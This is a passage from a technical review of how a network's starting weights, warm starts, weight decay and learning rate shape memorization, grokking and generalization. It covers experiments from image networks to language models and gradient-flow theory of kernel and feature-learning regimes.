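After each partial reset, accuracy drops until the network has relearned what it lost. Lee and colleagues designed a gentler method called Hare and Tortoise. It trains one network, the hare, in the ordinary way and keeps a running average of its weights, the tortoise. After every step, the tortoise keeps 99.9% of its own value and takes 0.1% from the hare. Every ten passes through the training data, the hare restarts from the tortoise's weights. Because the average changes slowly, short-lived changes in the hare's weights have little effect on it.

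After a single warm start, Hare and Tortoise did better than a fresh network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where warm starts had done the most damage and shrinking worked better. The team then retrained networks ten times as data accumulated and label errors fell from 50% to none. Hare and Tortoise again beat shrinking on the two CIFAR datasets and avoided the sudden drops. It did not on Tiny ImageNet, although the difference narrowed when the network could keep only 5,000 past examples, since a reset does more harm when the data used to train the old weights are gone.

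Large weights may be part of the problem, because weights tend to grow during long training. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) tests a method that scales the weights down a little throughout training. In the half-then-all experiment, this method gave higher test accuracy than shrink and perturb, which worked well on VGG16 but brought only small gains in smaller networks.

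### Raising the learning rate again

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain why large weights could trap a network. Many networks contain normalization steps that rescale the signals passing through them, so multiplying the weights before such a step by a constant leaves the output unchanged. For these weights, the learning rate means little by itself. What matters is how far a step moves the weights relative to their size, and for gradient descent this depends on the effective learning rate:

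effective learning rate = learning rate / (weight norm)²

The weight norm is squared because doubling the weights halves the gradient and also makes a step of any given size half as large relative to the weights. A network whose weights have doubled therefore learns as if its learning rate were a quarter as large. Adam's steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so for Adam the divisor is the weight norm itself.

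This gives a second explanation for shrink and perturb. In a normalized layer, multiplying the weights by 0.4 raises the effective learning rate by a factor of 1/0.4², or about six, without making the network less confident. Lyle and colleagues suggest that shrinking makes it easier to leave the current region of the loss at the existing learning rate. They propose raising the learning rate instead of shrinking the weights.

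In a test on CIFAR-10, researchers trained networks on 10%, 50% or all of the images for 70 passes, and then on all of them for another 70. Both stages began with a high learning rate that later fell. In one group, the researchers rescaled the weights after each step to keep the weight norm constant. These networks reached the same final accuracy whatever share of the images they started with. Networks with unconstrained weights had the same schedule and took steps of similar size, but their internal features changed less in the second stage, and warm starts still lowered their accuracy.

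This may explain why a standard schedule did not fix the networks of Ash and Adams. Resetting the learning rate has less effect if the weights have grown. Lyle and colleagues also tried raising the learning rate only when a sudden change in the loss suggested that the data had changed. That closed the gap as well, but removing either the automatic reset or the control of the weight norm made the results worse.

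The team see the same process in grokking, where a network has to replace features from its random initialization rather than features learned from old data. They could trigger grokking after several hundred thousand steps by raising the effective learning rate. This suggests that networks replace learned and random features in much the same way, and that starting from a model that memorizes does not pose a distinct problem. Raising the learning rate is less reliable in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and its own behaviour keeps changing the data. Repeated increases helped in some Atari games but made training unstable in others, so the schedule worked best when the increases stopped early.

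According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), the results of Ash and Adams indicate that a warm-started network is trapped in a region of poor solutions. But the experiments with learning rates show that whether a network is trapped depends on how large its updates are relative to its weights, and the person training it controls both.

### Starting points that help

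People have also used data to build better starting points. In an early example, *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Krähenbühl, Doersch and colleagues passed a sample of images through an untrained network and rescaled its weights so that all its units would learn at roughly the same rate. They could also set the weights from the statistics of small image patches. For image classification and object detection, this matched the best methods then available for pretraining without labels and was about a thousand times faster. Because the method uses only the images and not their labels, the network starts training with no memorized labels.

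Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, went further and took one part of a network's starting point, the embedding, from another network trained on the same task. The embedding is the layer that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers. Their main task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network trained on a quarter of all possible sums and had to predict the rest.

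The first experiment compared four hand-picked embeddings. One gave every number its own slot, so it contained no information about how the numbers relate. Another came from a commercial language model by OpenAI. With both, the network memorized the training sums and generalized only much later. With numbers written in binary, it progressed gradually. With an embedding made of sines and cosines, which suit clock arithmetic, it generalized perfectly as soon as it fitted the training sums. The benefit of an embedding depended on the task. For multiplication, binary numbers did not remove the delay.

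Usually nobody knows the right embedding in advance, so Xu and colleagues had a small network find one. Their method, GrokTransfer, has two steps:

1. Train a small network on the training set until it does reasonably well on held-out examples, even if it is far from perfect.
2. Copy its embedding into a larger network through a random matrix that matches the sizes, give all the other weights random values, and train the whole network.

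On modular addition, this removed most of the grokking delay. The small network can even have a different architecture from the large one.

A simpler task shows how an embedding from a mediocre network can be so useful. Each input is a list of 80,000 numbers. The first two are each +1 or −1, and the label is their product. The other 79,998 are noise of size 0.05, and there are so many that their squares add up to about 200, compared with 2 for the useful pair. A large network can easily distinguish its 400 training examples by their noise. In the experiment, it had fitted them by the fifth pass through the data but began to generalize only around the eightieth.

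Xu and colleagues then trained a network with only three hidden units. They proved that such a network can never exceed 75% accuracy on this task, because a perfect answer needs four units, one for each combination of signs. The small network did reach about 75%, and its units had picked out three of the four combinations, for example (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Multiplying the useful pair of each input by these weights gives:

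| Useful pair | Label | Embedding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, −2) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, 0, 2) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−2, 2, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (2, −2, 0) |

All four combinations are distinct in the embedding, including (1, 1), which had no unit of its own. The small network could not use this information because its units output zero for negative inputs. The embedding is taken before that cut-off, so it keeps the information, and most of the noise is gone. Xu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a larger network starting from this embedding generalizes without delay.

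Meta-learning goes further still and optimizes the starting weights themselves. One common approach takes a starting point, trains briefly from it on each of many small tasks, and measures the loss on held-out examples from those tasks. It then adjusts the starting point to make that loss smaller:

best start = the weights w that minimize the average held-out loss after a few training steps from w

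In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias in Neural Networks*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used meta-learning to separate the influence of initial weights from that of architecture. They meta-trained 430 models on three kinds of task, using four architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. The architectures differed in how well they generalized when training started from ordinary random weights. Starting from meta-learned weights greatly reduced these differences and sometimes removed them.

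Some of an architecture's apparent built-in advantage can therefore come from the starting weights, which counts against the view that architecture alone decides which fit a network reaches. Architecture may still matter, because where differences remained, the architectures that did well from random starts also tended to gain more from meta-learning. Every architecture generalized poorly on problems far from those used in meta-training, because the preference its starting weights had taken on from earlier tasks helped only when the new task was similar.

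### Why some inherited weights help and others harm

A good fit to the earlier data isn't enough to make a network a good starting point, since the harmful networks of Ash and Adams could fit theirs very well. The helpful starts were selected using held-out examples. GrokTransfer trains the small network until it does reasonably well on such examples, and meta-learning selects a start by its held-out loss after further training. Both procedures reject weights that only memorize, whereas an ordinary warm start uses whatever weights the last round of training produced.

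GrokTransfer also transfers much less, since the large network receives only one layer and learns the rest from random weights. This fits the finding of Maennel and colleagues that the harm from random-label pretraining comes mainly from the later layers. But Lee and colleagues found that resetting the last layers of a warm-started network helped only in VGG16, where those layers hold 18% of the weights. Memorized details may also be spread through the rest of the network.

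The relative size of the two datasets also matters. Ash and Adams pointed out that fine-tuning works well on models trained on ImageNet because the first dataset is large and the second is comparatively small. A network trained on a million varied images has to learn features that many of them share, and a small second dataset could not teach it those features. Language models also train on a vast body of text first and much less data afterwards, so their warm starts are unlike that of a network that has memorized half of CIFAR-10. Even so, *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) warns that a change of data can leave pretrained networks unable to overwrite old patterns.

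It would be useful to recognize a bad start from its weights before training further. *FIRE* (2026) lists several warning signs that researchers have proposed, including units that no longer respond, very large weights, and internal features that have lost much of their variety. Lee and colleagues checked measures of all three in their warm-started networks, and none consistently tracked test accuracy.

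## Experiments that change the size of the initial weights

Random-label starts and warm starts both carry over something the network has already learned. A simpler experiment is to start from ordinary random weights and make them all larger or smaller. These weights contain no memorized labels or old features, so the experiment shows whether the initial weight size matters by itself.

### A sweep of 25 sizes

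Das and colleagues trained ResNet-9, an image network with nine layers, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They drew each starting weight from a bell curve centred on zero, with

standard deviation = σ / √(number of inputs to the layer)

A σ of 1 is a common default. The experiment combined 25 values of σ, from 0.1 to 2.5, with five batch sizes, from 16 to 256, and five optimizers: plain SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay step) and Muon, a more recent method. Ten seeds for each of the 625 combinations made 6,250 networks. All trained for 300 passes through the data without augmentation, at a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually fell.

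To summarize each training procedure, they defined its initialization memory:

initialization memory = highest mean test accuracy − lowest mean test accuracy

Each mean covers the ten seeds at one initial weight size, and the rest of the procedure stays fixed. A value of zero means that the initial size made no difference to accuracy, whether that accuracy was good or bad. A wider range of sizes could give a larger value.

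At batch size 128, five of the sizes gave these test accuracies:

| σ | Plain SGD | Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| 0.5 | 72.7% | 87.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 87.6% |
| 1.8 | 62.0% | 86.1% |
| 2.5 | 58.6% | 84.5% |

SGD reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every initial weight size, yet its initialization memory was 26.5 points. Over all 25 sizes, initialization memory was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so weight decay can't explain why Adam depended so little on the size of the initial weights.

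With SGD, even networks that started with default-size weights were 17.5 points less accurate than those that started with the smallest weights. Accuracy fell gradually as the initial weights got larger, with no sharp boundary between networks that generalize and networks that memorize. The worst networks still did far better than the 10% expected from guessing.

Das and colleagues tested each network at the point in training when its loss on separate validation photographs was lowest. For SGD with the largest initial weights, this point usually came before the network had fitted all its training data. Further training raised validation accuracy only from 58.7% to 61.2% by the last pass, compared with 85.6% for the smallest weights. The gap between the largest and smallest weights was therefore almost as wide among networks that had fully fitted their data.

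Training for longer didn't narrow the spread in accuracy either. Das and colleagues ran SGD for 5,000 passes from five of the sizes, and the spread stayed at about 26 points. They used only one seed for this test, but accuracy varied by less than a point between seeds in the main runs, so one seed is enough to rule out a large improvement.

### What removes the dependence on size

Smaller batches reduced SGD's initialization memory slightly, to 22.8 points at batch size 16. Momentum cut it to 10.9 points there but barely helped at 128. The learning rate and a penalty on the squared weights, which acts as weight decay under plain SGD, had much larger effects in combination. At batch size 128, the spread in test accuracy was:

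| Initial learning rate | No penalty | Penalty 0.001 | Penalty 0.005 | Penalty 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 23.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Raising the learning rate tenfold removed less than 3 points of the spread, and the strongest penalty alone removed 8. Together they removed nearly all of it. As with warm starts, a penalty that has little effect at a low learning rate can work well at a higher one. Das and colleagues conclude that the accumulated strength of regularization matters more than the number of passes. In the last cell, every initial size reached between 88.4% and 88.7%, which is higher than the best result without the penalty.

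Das and colleagues also tested a standard recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation. At batch size 128, it gave 94.2% test accuracy from both the smallest and the largest initial weights. They tried only these two weight sizes, but those were the best and worst for plain SGD. At batch size 16 the recipe was unstable, and some runs nearly diverged in the first pass, which they attribute to steps too large for so small a batch.

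Liu and colleagues had used almost the same recipe to remove the harm from starting with weights trained on random labels. The recipe therefore works both when the initial weights carry misleading content and when only their size is wrong. Augmentation alone does less here. It reduced SGD's spread at batch size 128 to 18.9 points, and the networks with the largest weights then reached only 76.2% training accuracy.

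Das and colleagues argue that the same regularizers improve generalization and erase the influence of the starting point. The SGD results fit this well, but a procedure can depend little on its starting point and still generalize less well than another. With augmentation, Adam's accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points between the two extreme initial sizes, but it was only about 89%, five points below the standard SGD recipe.

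### The link with the learning rate

Large initial weights may do harm partly because the training steps are too small relative to them. Most of ResNet-9's layers are normalized, so the effective learning rate described by Lyle and colleagues applies to them. Under SGD, this rate falls with the square of the weight norm, so starting with weights 25 times as large makes it 625 times smaller. Under Adam, it becomes only 25 times smaller, which may be why Adam depends less on the initial size.

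If this is right, two SGD runs with the same ratio of learning rate to σ² should generalize about equally well. The published accuracies at batch size 128 fit this prediction. Two settings with the same ratio, σ = 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.001 and σ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, gave 85.0% and 84.8%. At batch size 16, however, they gave 88.1% and 81.1%. Training accuracy at the higher learning rate averaged only 90.8% at this batch size, so the steps were probably too noisy. The ratio also doesn't account for the final layer, which has no normalization after it, or for any growth of the weights during training.

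Even if this explanation is only partial, it fits Lyle and colleagues' suggestion that large random initial weights and warm starts pose much the same problem.

### Failure to train in deeper networks

Das and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of 56 and 110 layers. At batch size 128, SGD's spread was 24.2 points for the 56-layer network and 20.4 for the 110-layer one, slightly less than for ResNet-9. But the deeper networks failed differently. Starting from the largest weights, ResNet-56 reached only 60.7% training accuracy and 47.1% test accuracy, so it had failed to learn its training data rather than memorizing it without generalizing.

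Depth may not be the only cause. ResNet-56 has 0.86 million weights, compared with 6.58 million in ResNet-9, and the deeper networks stopped training early if validation loss had not improved for 30 passes. They also average features before the final layer, while ResNet-9 takes the largest value. When Das and colleagues switched ResNet-9 to averaging and changed nothing else, its training accuracy from the largest initial weights fell from 99.5% to 85.5%.

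All these experiments used ResNets on CIFAR-10 and scaled every layer's initial weights by the same factor. Das and colleagues describe both choices as limitations and suggest that testing language models is among the most pressing next steps.

### Composite functions in transformers

Language models use the transformer architecture, in which layers called attention combine information from different positions in a text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained small transformers on an artificial task with two possible ways to generalize. The numbers 1 to 4 each stand for an operation:

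| Symbol | Operation |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | add 5 |
| 2 | add 1 |
| 3 | subtract 2 |
| 4 | subtract 8 |

Each example is a list of nine numbers. Two of these symbols appear side by side in the list, and the network has to apply both operations to the number just before them. The other numbers don't affect the answer. If the list contains 23, 1, 2 in a row, the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

There are 16 ordered pairs of symbols, and the training data follow the rule for 14 of them. The pair (3, 4) is a deliberate exception, always labeled x − 6 although the rule gives x − 10. The pair (4, 3) never appears in training. A network that has learned the four operations separately should output x − 10 for it, while one that treats (4, 3) as the mirror image of (3, 4) should output x − 6.

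Zhang and colleagues set the initial weight size with an exponent γ:

standard deviation = (1 / number of inputs)^γ

A larger γ means smaller initial weights. For a layer with 400 inputs, the usual γ of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.8 gives about 0.008, six times smaller. Networks with small initial weights learned x − 10 for the unseen pair, and those with larger ones learned x − 6. Deep networks with even larger initial weights made errors on familiar pairs when these appeared in new lists. The language model architecture GPT-2 showed the same trend over four runs.

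For each seed in the main experiment, they trained at nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers. The results therefore indicate which answers a given initial size can produce, not how often a single run would produce them.

Zhang and colleagues call the x − 10 solution reasoning-based and the x − 6 solution memory-based. The second name is somewhat misleading. Two steps of adding or subtracting fixed numbers give the same result in either order, so the other five mirror pairs in the training data, such as (1, 2) and (2, 1), share their answers. A network that ignores order has found a real regularity, and it also does well on new lists with familiar pairs. Both solutions generalize in the ordinary sense, and the size of the initial weights affects which regularity the network extends to the missing case. Only the failures from very large initial weights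 are memorization in the usual sense.

The two kinds of network also compute their answers differently. In networks that start with large weights, the first attention layer merges the two symbols into one signal, which is the same for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and the second layer combines that signal with the number. In networks that start with small weights, the first layer combines the number with each symbol separately, and the second layer combines the results.

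Zhang and colleagues suggest that complexity explains this. Large weights can fit the data with small relative changes, which leave the network's internal features nearly unchanged (the kernel regime). Small weights have to grow, and this reshapes the features (the feature-learning regime). If growth stops once the network fits the data, training should produce the solution that needs the least growth, and learning four separate operations needs less than learning ten unordered pairs. In networks that started with small weights, they found that many units' weights pointed in a few shared directions, which they call condensation, and that the embeddings of the numbers lay in numerical order. These findings come from measuring the networks' growth during training and their final state, so they are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it.

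At the usual γ of 0.5, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay also moved a three-layer transformer towards the rule-based answer, so changing the initial weights is not the only way to get it. Zhang and colleagues also note that initial weight size influences grokking, as the study *Omnigrok* had found.

### Why small starts learn rules first

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, trained a two-layer transformer on a dataset that mixed addition with memorization. Ten symbols stood for numbers to add, and pairs of ten other symbols had random answers that the network could only memorize. With large initial weights (γ of 0.3), the network fitted both tasks at the same rate and never learned the additions held out of training. With small initial weights (γ of 0.8, since a higher γ means smaller weights), it learned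 the additions first, including those held out, and the random answers later.

They explain this through the network's embeddings of the symbols. When all weights are tiny, the network gives every answer about the same probability. In a simplified model, each embedding then changes according to

change in embedding ∝ frequency of the symbol × (distribution of its answers − uniform distribution), passed back through the later weights

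Adding a larger number gives a larger answer, so the symbols for addition have different distributions of answers, and their embeddings soon separate. The random symbols all have nearly the same distribution, so their embeddings stay similar. For some time, the network can barely distinguish these symbols and can't memorize which answer belongs to which. With larger initial weights, the embeddings already differ at the start, so the network can begin memorizing right away.

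### When smaller is not better

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, tested a harder version of the task. Each of eight symbols stood for a random reshuffling of 16 items, so the order of two symbols now mattered. Ali trained small transformers on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and tested them on the other 19.

Without weight decay, accuracy on the unseen pairs was only 13% to 17% at every initial size, so small initial weights alone were not enough for the network to learn the rule. With a suitable amount of weight decay, accuracy peaked at 90% when the initial weights were 0.8 times the default size. Smaller weights gave less reliable results. At 1.1 times the default, all 12 seeds reached at least 84%, but at half the default only 8 of 12 exceeded 50%. Ali suggests that networks with small initial weights need more time than these runs allowed.

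The timing of weight decay mattered too. In runs of 20,000 steps, applying weight decay for only 5,000 steps in the middle gave 93% accuracy, about the same as applying it throughout. Applying it for only the first or last 5,000 steps gave 15%. The starting weights alone therefore did not determine the outcome, because weight decay applied thousands of steps later could still change it.

These results need replication. Under the paper's update rule, the total weight decay would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by only about 6%, which seems small for such a large effect. Ali also found no such window when networks learned modular arithmetic, where constant weight decay worked better.

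### Larger language models

The first large test changed both the size of the initial weights and the strength of weight decay. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary initial weights and weak weight decay with smaller initial weights and weight decay ten times as strong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 40.2% for a model with 0.9 billion weights, and from 52.8% to 63.8% for one with 2.4 billion. The average gains over 15 tests were 4.6 and 3.4 points.

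Much of the gain in the larger model may come from weight decay. Smaller starting weights had caused sudden jumps in the loss, so the team raised γ only from 0.5 to 0.58, which roughly halves the starting weights in a layer with 2,048 inputs. They also found that models with 180 million weights ended with similar weight norms under strong weight decay, even when their starting weights differed in size. Das and colleagues saw something similar in image networks.

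A later study by the same group, *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), compared models trained at γ of 0.5 and 1. With a standard architecture, the smaller initialization lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion weights, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. On this evidence alone, the benefit almost disappears as models get larger.

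They traced the loss of benefit to two parts of the architecture. The first is a normalization step that divides each signal by

√(mean squared signal + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, usually 0.00001. In a model 2,048 units wide, a γ of 1 makes the mean squared signal about 0.00000024 at the start, so ε dominates the sum. The normalized signal then has only about 15% of its intended size. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹² lowered the 1.5-billion model's loss by 0.038 from the small start and by 0.001 from the ordinary one.

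The other part is attention, which tends to put too much weight on the first token (the first piece of the text). Small initial weights made this worse. Adding a gate that can turn down the output of each attention unit lowered the loss by a further 0.047 when training started from small weights, compared with 0.004 when it started from ordinary ones.

With both changes, the benefit persisted as the models grew. Hang and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to having about 79% more weights. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, average accuracy on eight tests rose from 22.5% to 25.0%. The pattern was the same in mixture-of-experts models of up to about 3 billion total weights, which use only some of their weights for each token.

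There was also a limit to how small the weights should be. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole network. At the start, the ratio of everything the layers add to the original signal is roughly

(width of the model)^(1 − γ)

At a γ of 1 the two are about equal. Beyond that, the layers contribute almost nothing at first, and the loss got worse.

It is less clear whether these models reason more and memorize less. Hang and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately hard tokens that depend on earlier context, and interpret this as better reasoning. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, rose by 4.2 points, while scores on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose by only 1.3. A general improvement in learning would explain these results at least as well as a shift from memorizing to learning rules.

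The models also made only one pass through their training text, so the size of the initial weights was not determining which perfect fit they reached, as it was in the image networks. Experiments have found an effect of initial weight size in language models with up to a few billion weights, but in the direct comparison it appeared only after changes to the architecture. All the evidence at that scale comes from one research group.

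## Mathematical results on when training forgets its start

Experiments show that some ways of training remove the influence of the starting weights and others preserve it, but they rarely show why. In small enough models, we can calculate the whole path of training and see what removes that influence. Most of these calculations replace gradient descent with gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the weights move along a smooth curve. Time in gradient flow corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so 100 units of time correspond to 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

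### A quantity that gradient flow never changes

Das and colleagues use a model with two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input x by both of them. Its loss on an example with label y is (abx − y)². Let g stand for 2x(abx − y), the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga

Multiplying the first rate by 2a gives the rate at which a² changes, and multiplying the second by 2b gives the rate for b². Both equal −2gab, so a² and b² always change by the same amount, and a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training.

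Suppose x and y are both 1, so every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits perfectly. Training that starts at (2, 2), where a² − b² is 0, ends at (1, 1). Training that starts at (1, 6), where a² − b² is −35, ends at about (0.17, 5.92), the only pair of positive weights with that difference and a product of 1.

Weight decay of strength λ adds −λa to the first rate and −λb to the second. The terms with g still cancel, which leaves

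a² − b² = starting value × e^(−2λt)

With λ = 0.01, the start at (1, 6) then leads to these weights:

| Time | a² − b² | Weights | a² + b² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just after fitting | −35 | (0.17, 5.92) | 35.1 |
| 100 | −4.7 | (0.45, 2.22) | 5.1 |
| 300 | −0.09 | (0.98, 1.02) | 2.0 |

The table treats the product as exactly 1, although weight decay keeps it up to half a percent lower. By time 300, the weights are almost the same as those reached from the start at (2, 2).

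Das and colleagues proved the same two results for linear networks of any depth, whose layers only multiply and add. Each pair of neighbouring layers has its own version of a² − b².

All the perfect fits of the two-weight model compute the same function, since abx equals x whenever ab = 1. The starting point therefore affects the final weights but not the outputs. It can affect a model's outputs on new examples only if different perfect fits give different outputs on those examples.

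### When the start changes the function

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a model of this kind, the diagonal linear network. With two inputs it computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂²

Training adjusts the u's and v's, which all start at the same value α. Both w's are therefore zero at the start, so networks with different α initially give identical outputs.

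Weights (w₁, w₂) perfectly fit a single training example with inputs (2, 1) and label 2 when 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. Among the pairs that satisfy this equation, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), and (1, 0) has the smallest L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). If the true rule is (1, 0), the label always equals the first input. The right answer for the new input (1, 3) is then 1, but the weights (0.8, 0.4) give 2.

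Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one with the smallest value of

Q = α² × [q(w₁/α²) + q(w₂/α²)], with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

When α is large, Q behaves like the sum of squares, and when α is tiny it behaves like the sum of absolute values. Solving the example for several starts gives:

| α | w₁ | w₂ | Output for (1, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
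| Very large | 0.800 | 0.400 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.02 |
| Near zero | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

Every row fits the training example perfectly.

The reason is that the u's grow like money earning compound interest:

du₁/dt = 4(label − output) × x₁ × u₁

The same holds for u₂ with the input x₂. Because x₁ is twice x₂, u₁ grows at twice the percentage rate of u₂. Starting from 0.01, u₁ has to grow about a hundredfold to reach 1. In that time u₂ grows only tenfold, to 0.1, and its square contributes just 0.01 to w₂. When α is large, a tiny percentage change is enough to fit the example, so compounding has a negligible effect and w₁ moves twice as far as w₂.

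Reaching the L1 solution can require an extremely small starting scale α. Woodworth and colleagues prove that training ends close to the L2 solution once α is moderately large, but their guarantee for L1 requires α to be exponentially small. If we change the example's inputs to (1.1, 1) and its label to 1.1, the two weights grow at nearly the same rate, and training from α = 0.01 leaves w₂ at about 0.32. Reducing w₂ to 0.01 would require an α of about 10⁻¹¹. Training from ordinary small weights will therefore often end between the two solutions.

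The difference matters most when only a few of many inputs affect the label. If r of the d inputs affect it, the L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalize, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d.

The overall size of the weights isn't the only thing that counts. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) covers layers that start at different sizes, and finds that the outcome depends on

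α × (1 + s²) / (1 − s²)

where s is 0 when the layers start equal and approaches 1 or −1 as one of them dominates. At s = 0.9 this is about 9.5 times as large as at s = 0, so a lopsided start can behave like a much larger one.

### The kernel and feature-learning regimes

The two ends of the table illustrate a distinction that applies to networks in general. Close to its starting weights w₀, any smooth network is approximately

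f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for a given input. If the approximation holds throughout training, these numbers act as fixed features, and the network is a linear model that combines them. This is called the kernel regime, after kernel methods, which predict by comparing new inputs with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. In the feature-learning regime, often called the rich regime, the features change to suit the data.

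Large starting weights lead to the kernel regime because they make the output very sensitive to small changes in them. In many plain networks with L layers, called homogeneous networks, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. If the weights of such a network have size α, changing the output by 1 requires moving them by roughly 1/α^(L−1), which is a fraction 1/α^L of their size. With two layers and an α of 10, the weights move by about 1% of their size, which is too little to change the features much.

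In the kernel regime, gradient flow on the squared error finds the perfect fit closest to the starting function, with distance measured using the starting features. The start therefore decides which fit the network reaches, but that fit does not have to be a memorizing one. If the true rule in the example had been (0.8, 0.4), only the large start would have generalized perfectly.

Classification differs because the usual loss never reaches zero and the weights keep growing. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) notes that infinitely long training gives the feature-learning solution however large the starting weights are. For classifiers, then, the practical question is how long the start's influence lasts.

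### How long a large start matters

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, answered this question for training with a small amount of weight decay. They multiplied a fixed set of starting weights by a large number α and proved that the behaviour of the network changes at a time of about

(1/λ) log α

The network changes solutions around time (1/λ) log α. For any c between 0 and 1, as α grows without limit, the network still fits the training data with the kernel solution at time (1 − c)(1/λ) log α. By time (1 + c)(1/λ) log α, it has come close to weights that satisfy the conditions for the smallest norm or, in classification, for the widest margin between the classes.

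The formula comes from the first phase, when weight decay shrinks the weights to about αe^(−λt). Their direction barely changes during this phase, because tiny changes in direction are enough to fit the data. At time (1/λ) log α, the weights have shrunk to a size of about 1. Tiny changes are then no longer enough, and the features have to change. The two-weight model gives the same time, since weight decay brings a² − b² from α² down to 1 at exactly (1/λ) log α.

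With α = 100 and weight decay λ = 0.001, the change comes at a time of about 4,600. Squaring α to 10,000 only doubles this time. Halving λ also doubles it. The change is fast compared with the wait before it, but it may still take many steps.

Lyu and colleagues tested the theory on a model that fills in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. Their theorem implies that the kernel solution is 0 at every missing entry except those whose mirror image is known. With α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts the change at about 230,000 steps. The model fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, and its error on the missing entries fell sharply after about a million. This is about four times the predicted number of steps, which is reasonable agreement for a theorem about infinitely large α.

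Lyu and colleagues also constructed a case in which the change lowers test accuracy. They trained a diagonal linear network on 32 examples from two classes with a wide L2 margin between them, which suits the kernel solution. Test accuracy reached 100% early on, then dropped to nearly 50% with longer training, which they call misgrokking. In the opposite case, with 100,000 inputs of which only three mattered, leaving the kernel regime raised test accuracy to 100%. Forgetting the start therefore helps only when the later solution suits the data better than the kernel solution.

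Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, studied linear regression in which only a few inputs matter. For labels without noise, they constructed a family of norms that depend on a number κ. When κ is below 1, penalizing the norm leads to a perfect fit to the training data that recovers the true weights. When κ is above 1, the fit is still perfect, but the error on new data is as large as that of a model that always predicts zero. They also calculated that, as the training error approaches zero, the error on new data falls more when the norm is closer to L1 and when fewer inputs matter.

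The theorem of Lyu and colleagues requires a smooth, homogeneous network whose output is zero at the start, trained by gradient flow. Ordinary networks often violate all of these conditions. The common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, are not smooth at zero. Constant terms can break homogeneity, and a network with large random weights gives large random outputs. The theorem also guarantees only weights that satisfy first-order conditions for the smallest norm or widest margin, so other weights may have a smaller norm or a wider margin.

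### Moving along the zero-loss set

Training can have two phases even without a large start. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a similar result for starts of any fixed size, as the weight decay becomes very small:

1. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, until they reach the zero-loss set.
2. Over a time of about 1/λ, they drift along the set, always in the direction that reduces their norm fastest without leaving it.

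This agrees with the formula of Lyu and colleagues, because log α is just a constant when the start is fixed.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) explains why the weights stay on the set. Near the set, the gradient of the loss points almost straight back towards it. The gradient can therefore cancel any part of the weight decay that would spoil the fit, but it has almost no effect along the set, where only weight decay moves the weights. Muşat used this to derive an equation for the first layer of a two-layer network after memorization. Simulating the equation on modular addition reproduced delayed generalization, with the training loss at exactly zero throughout.

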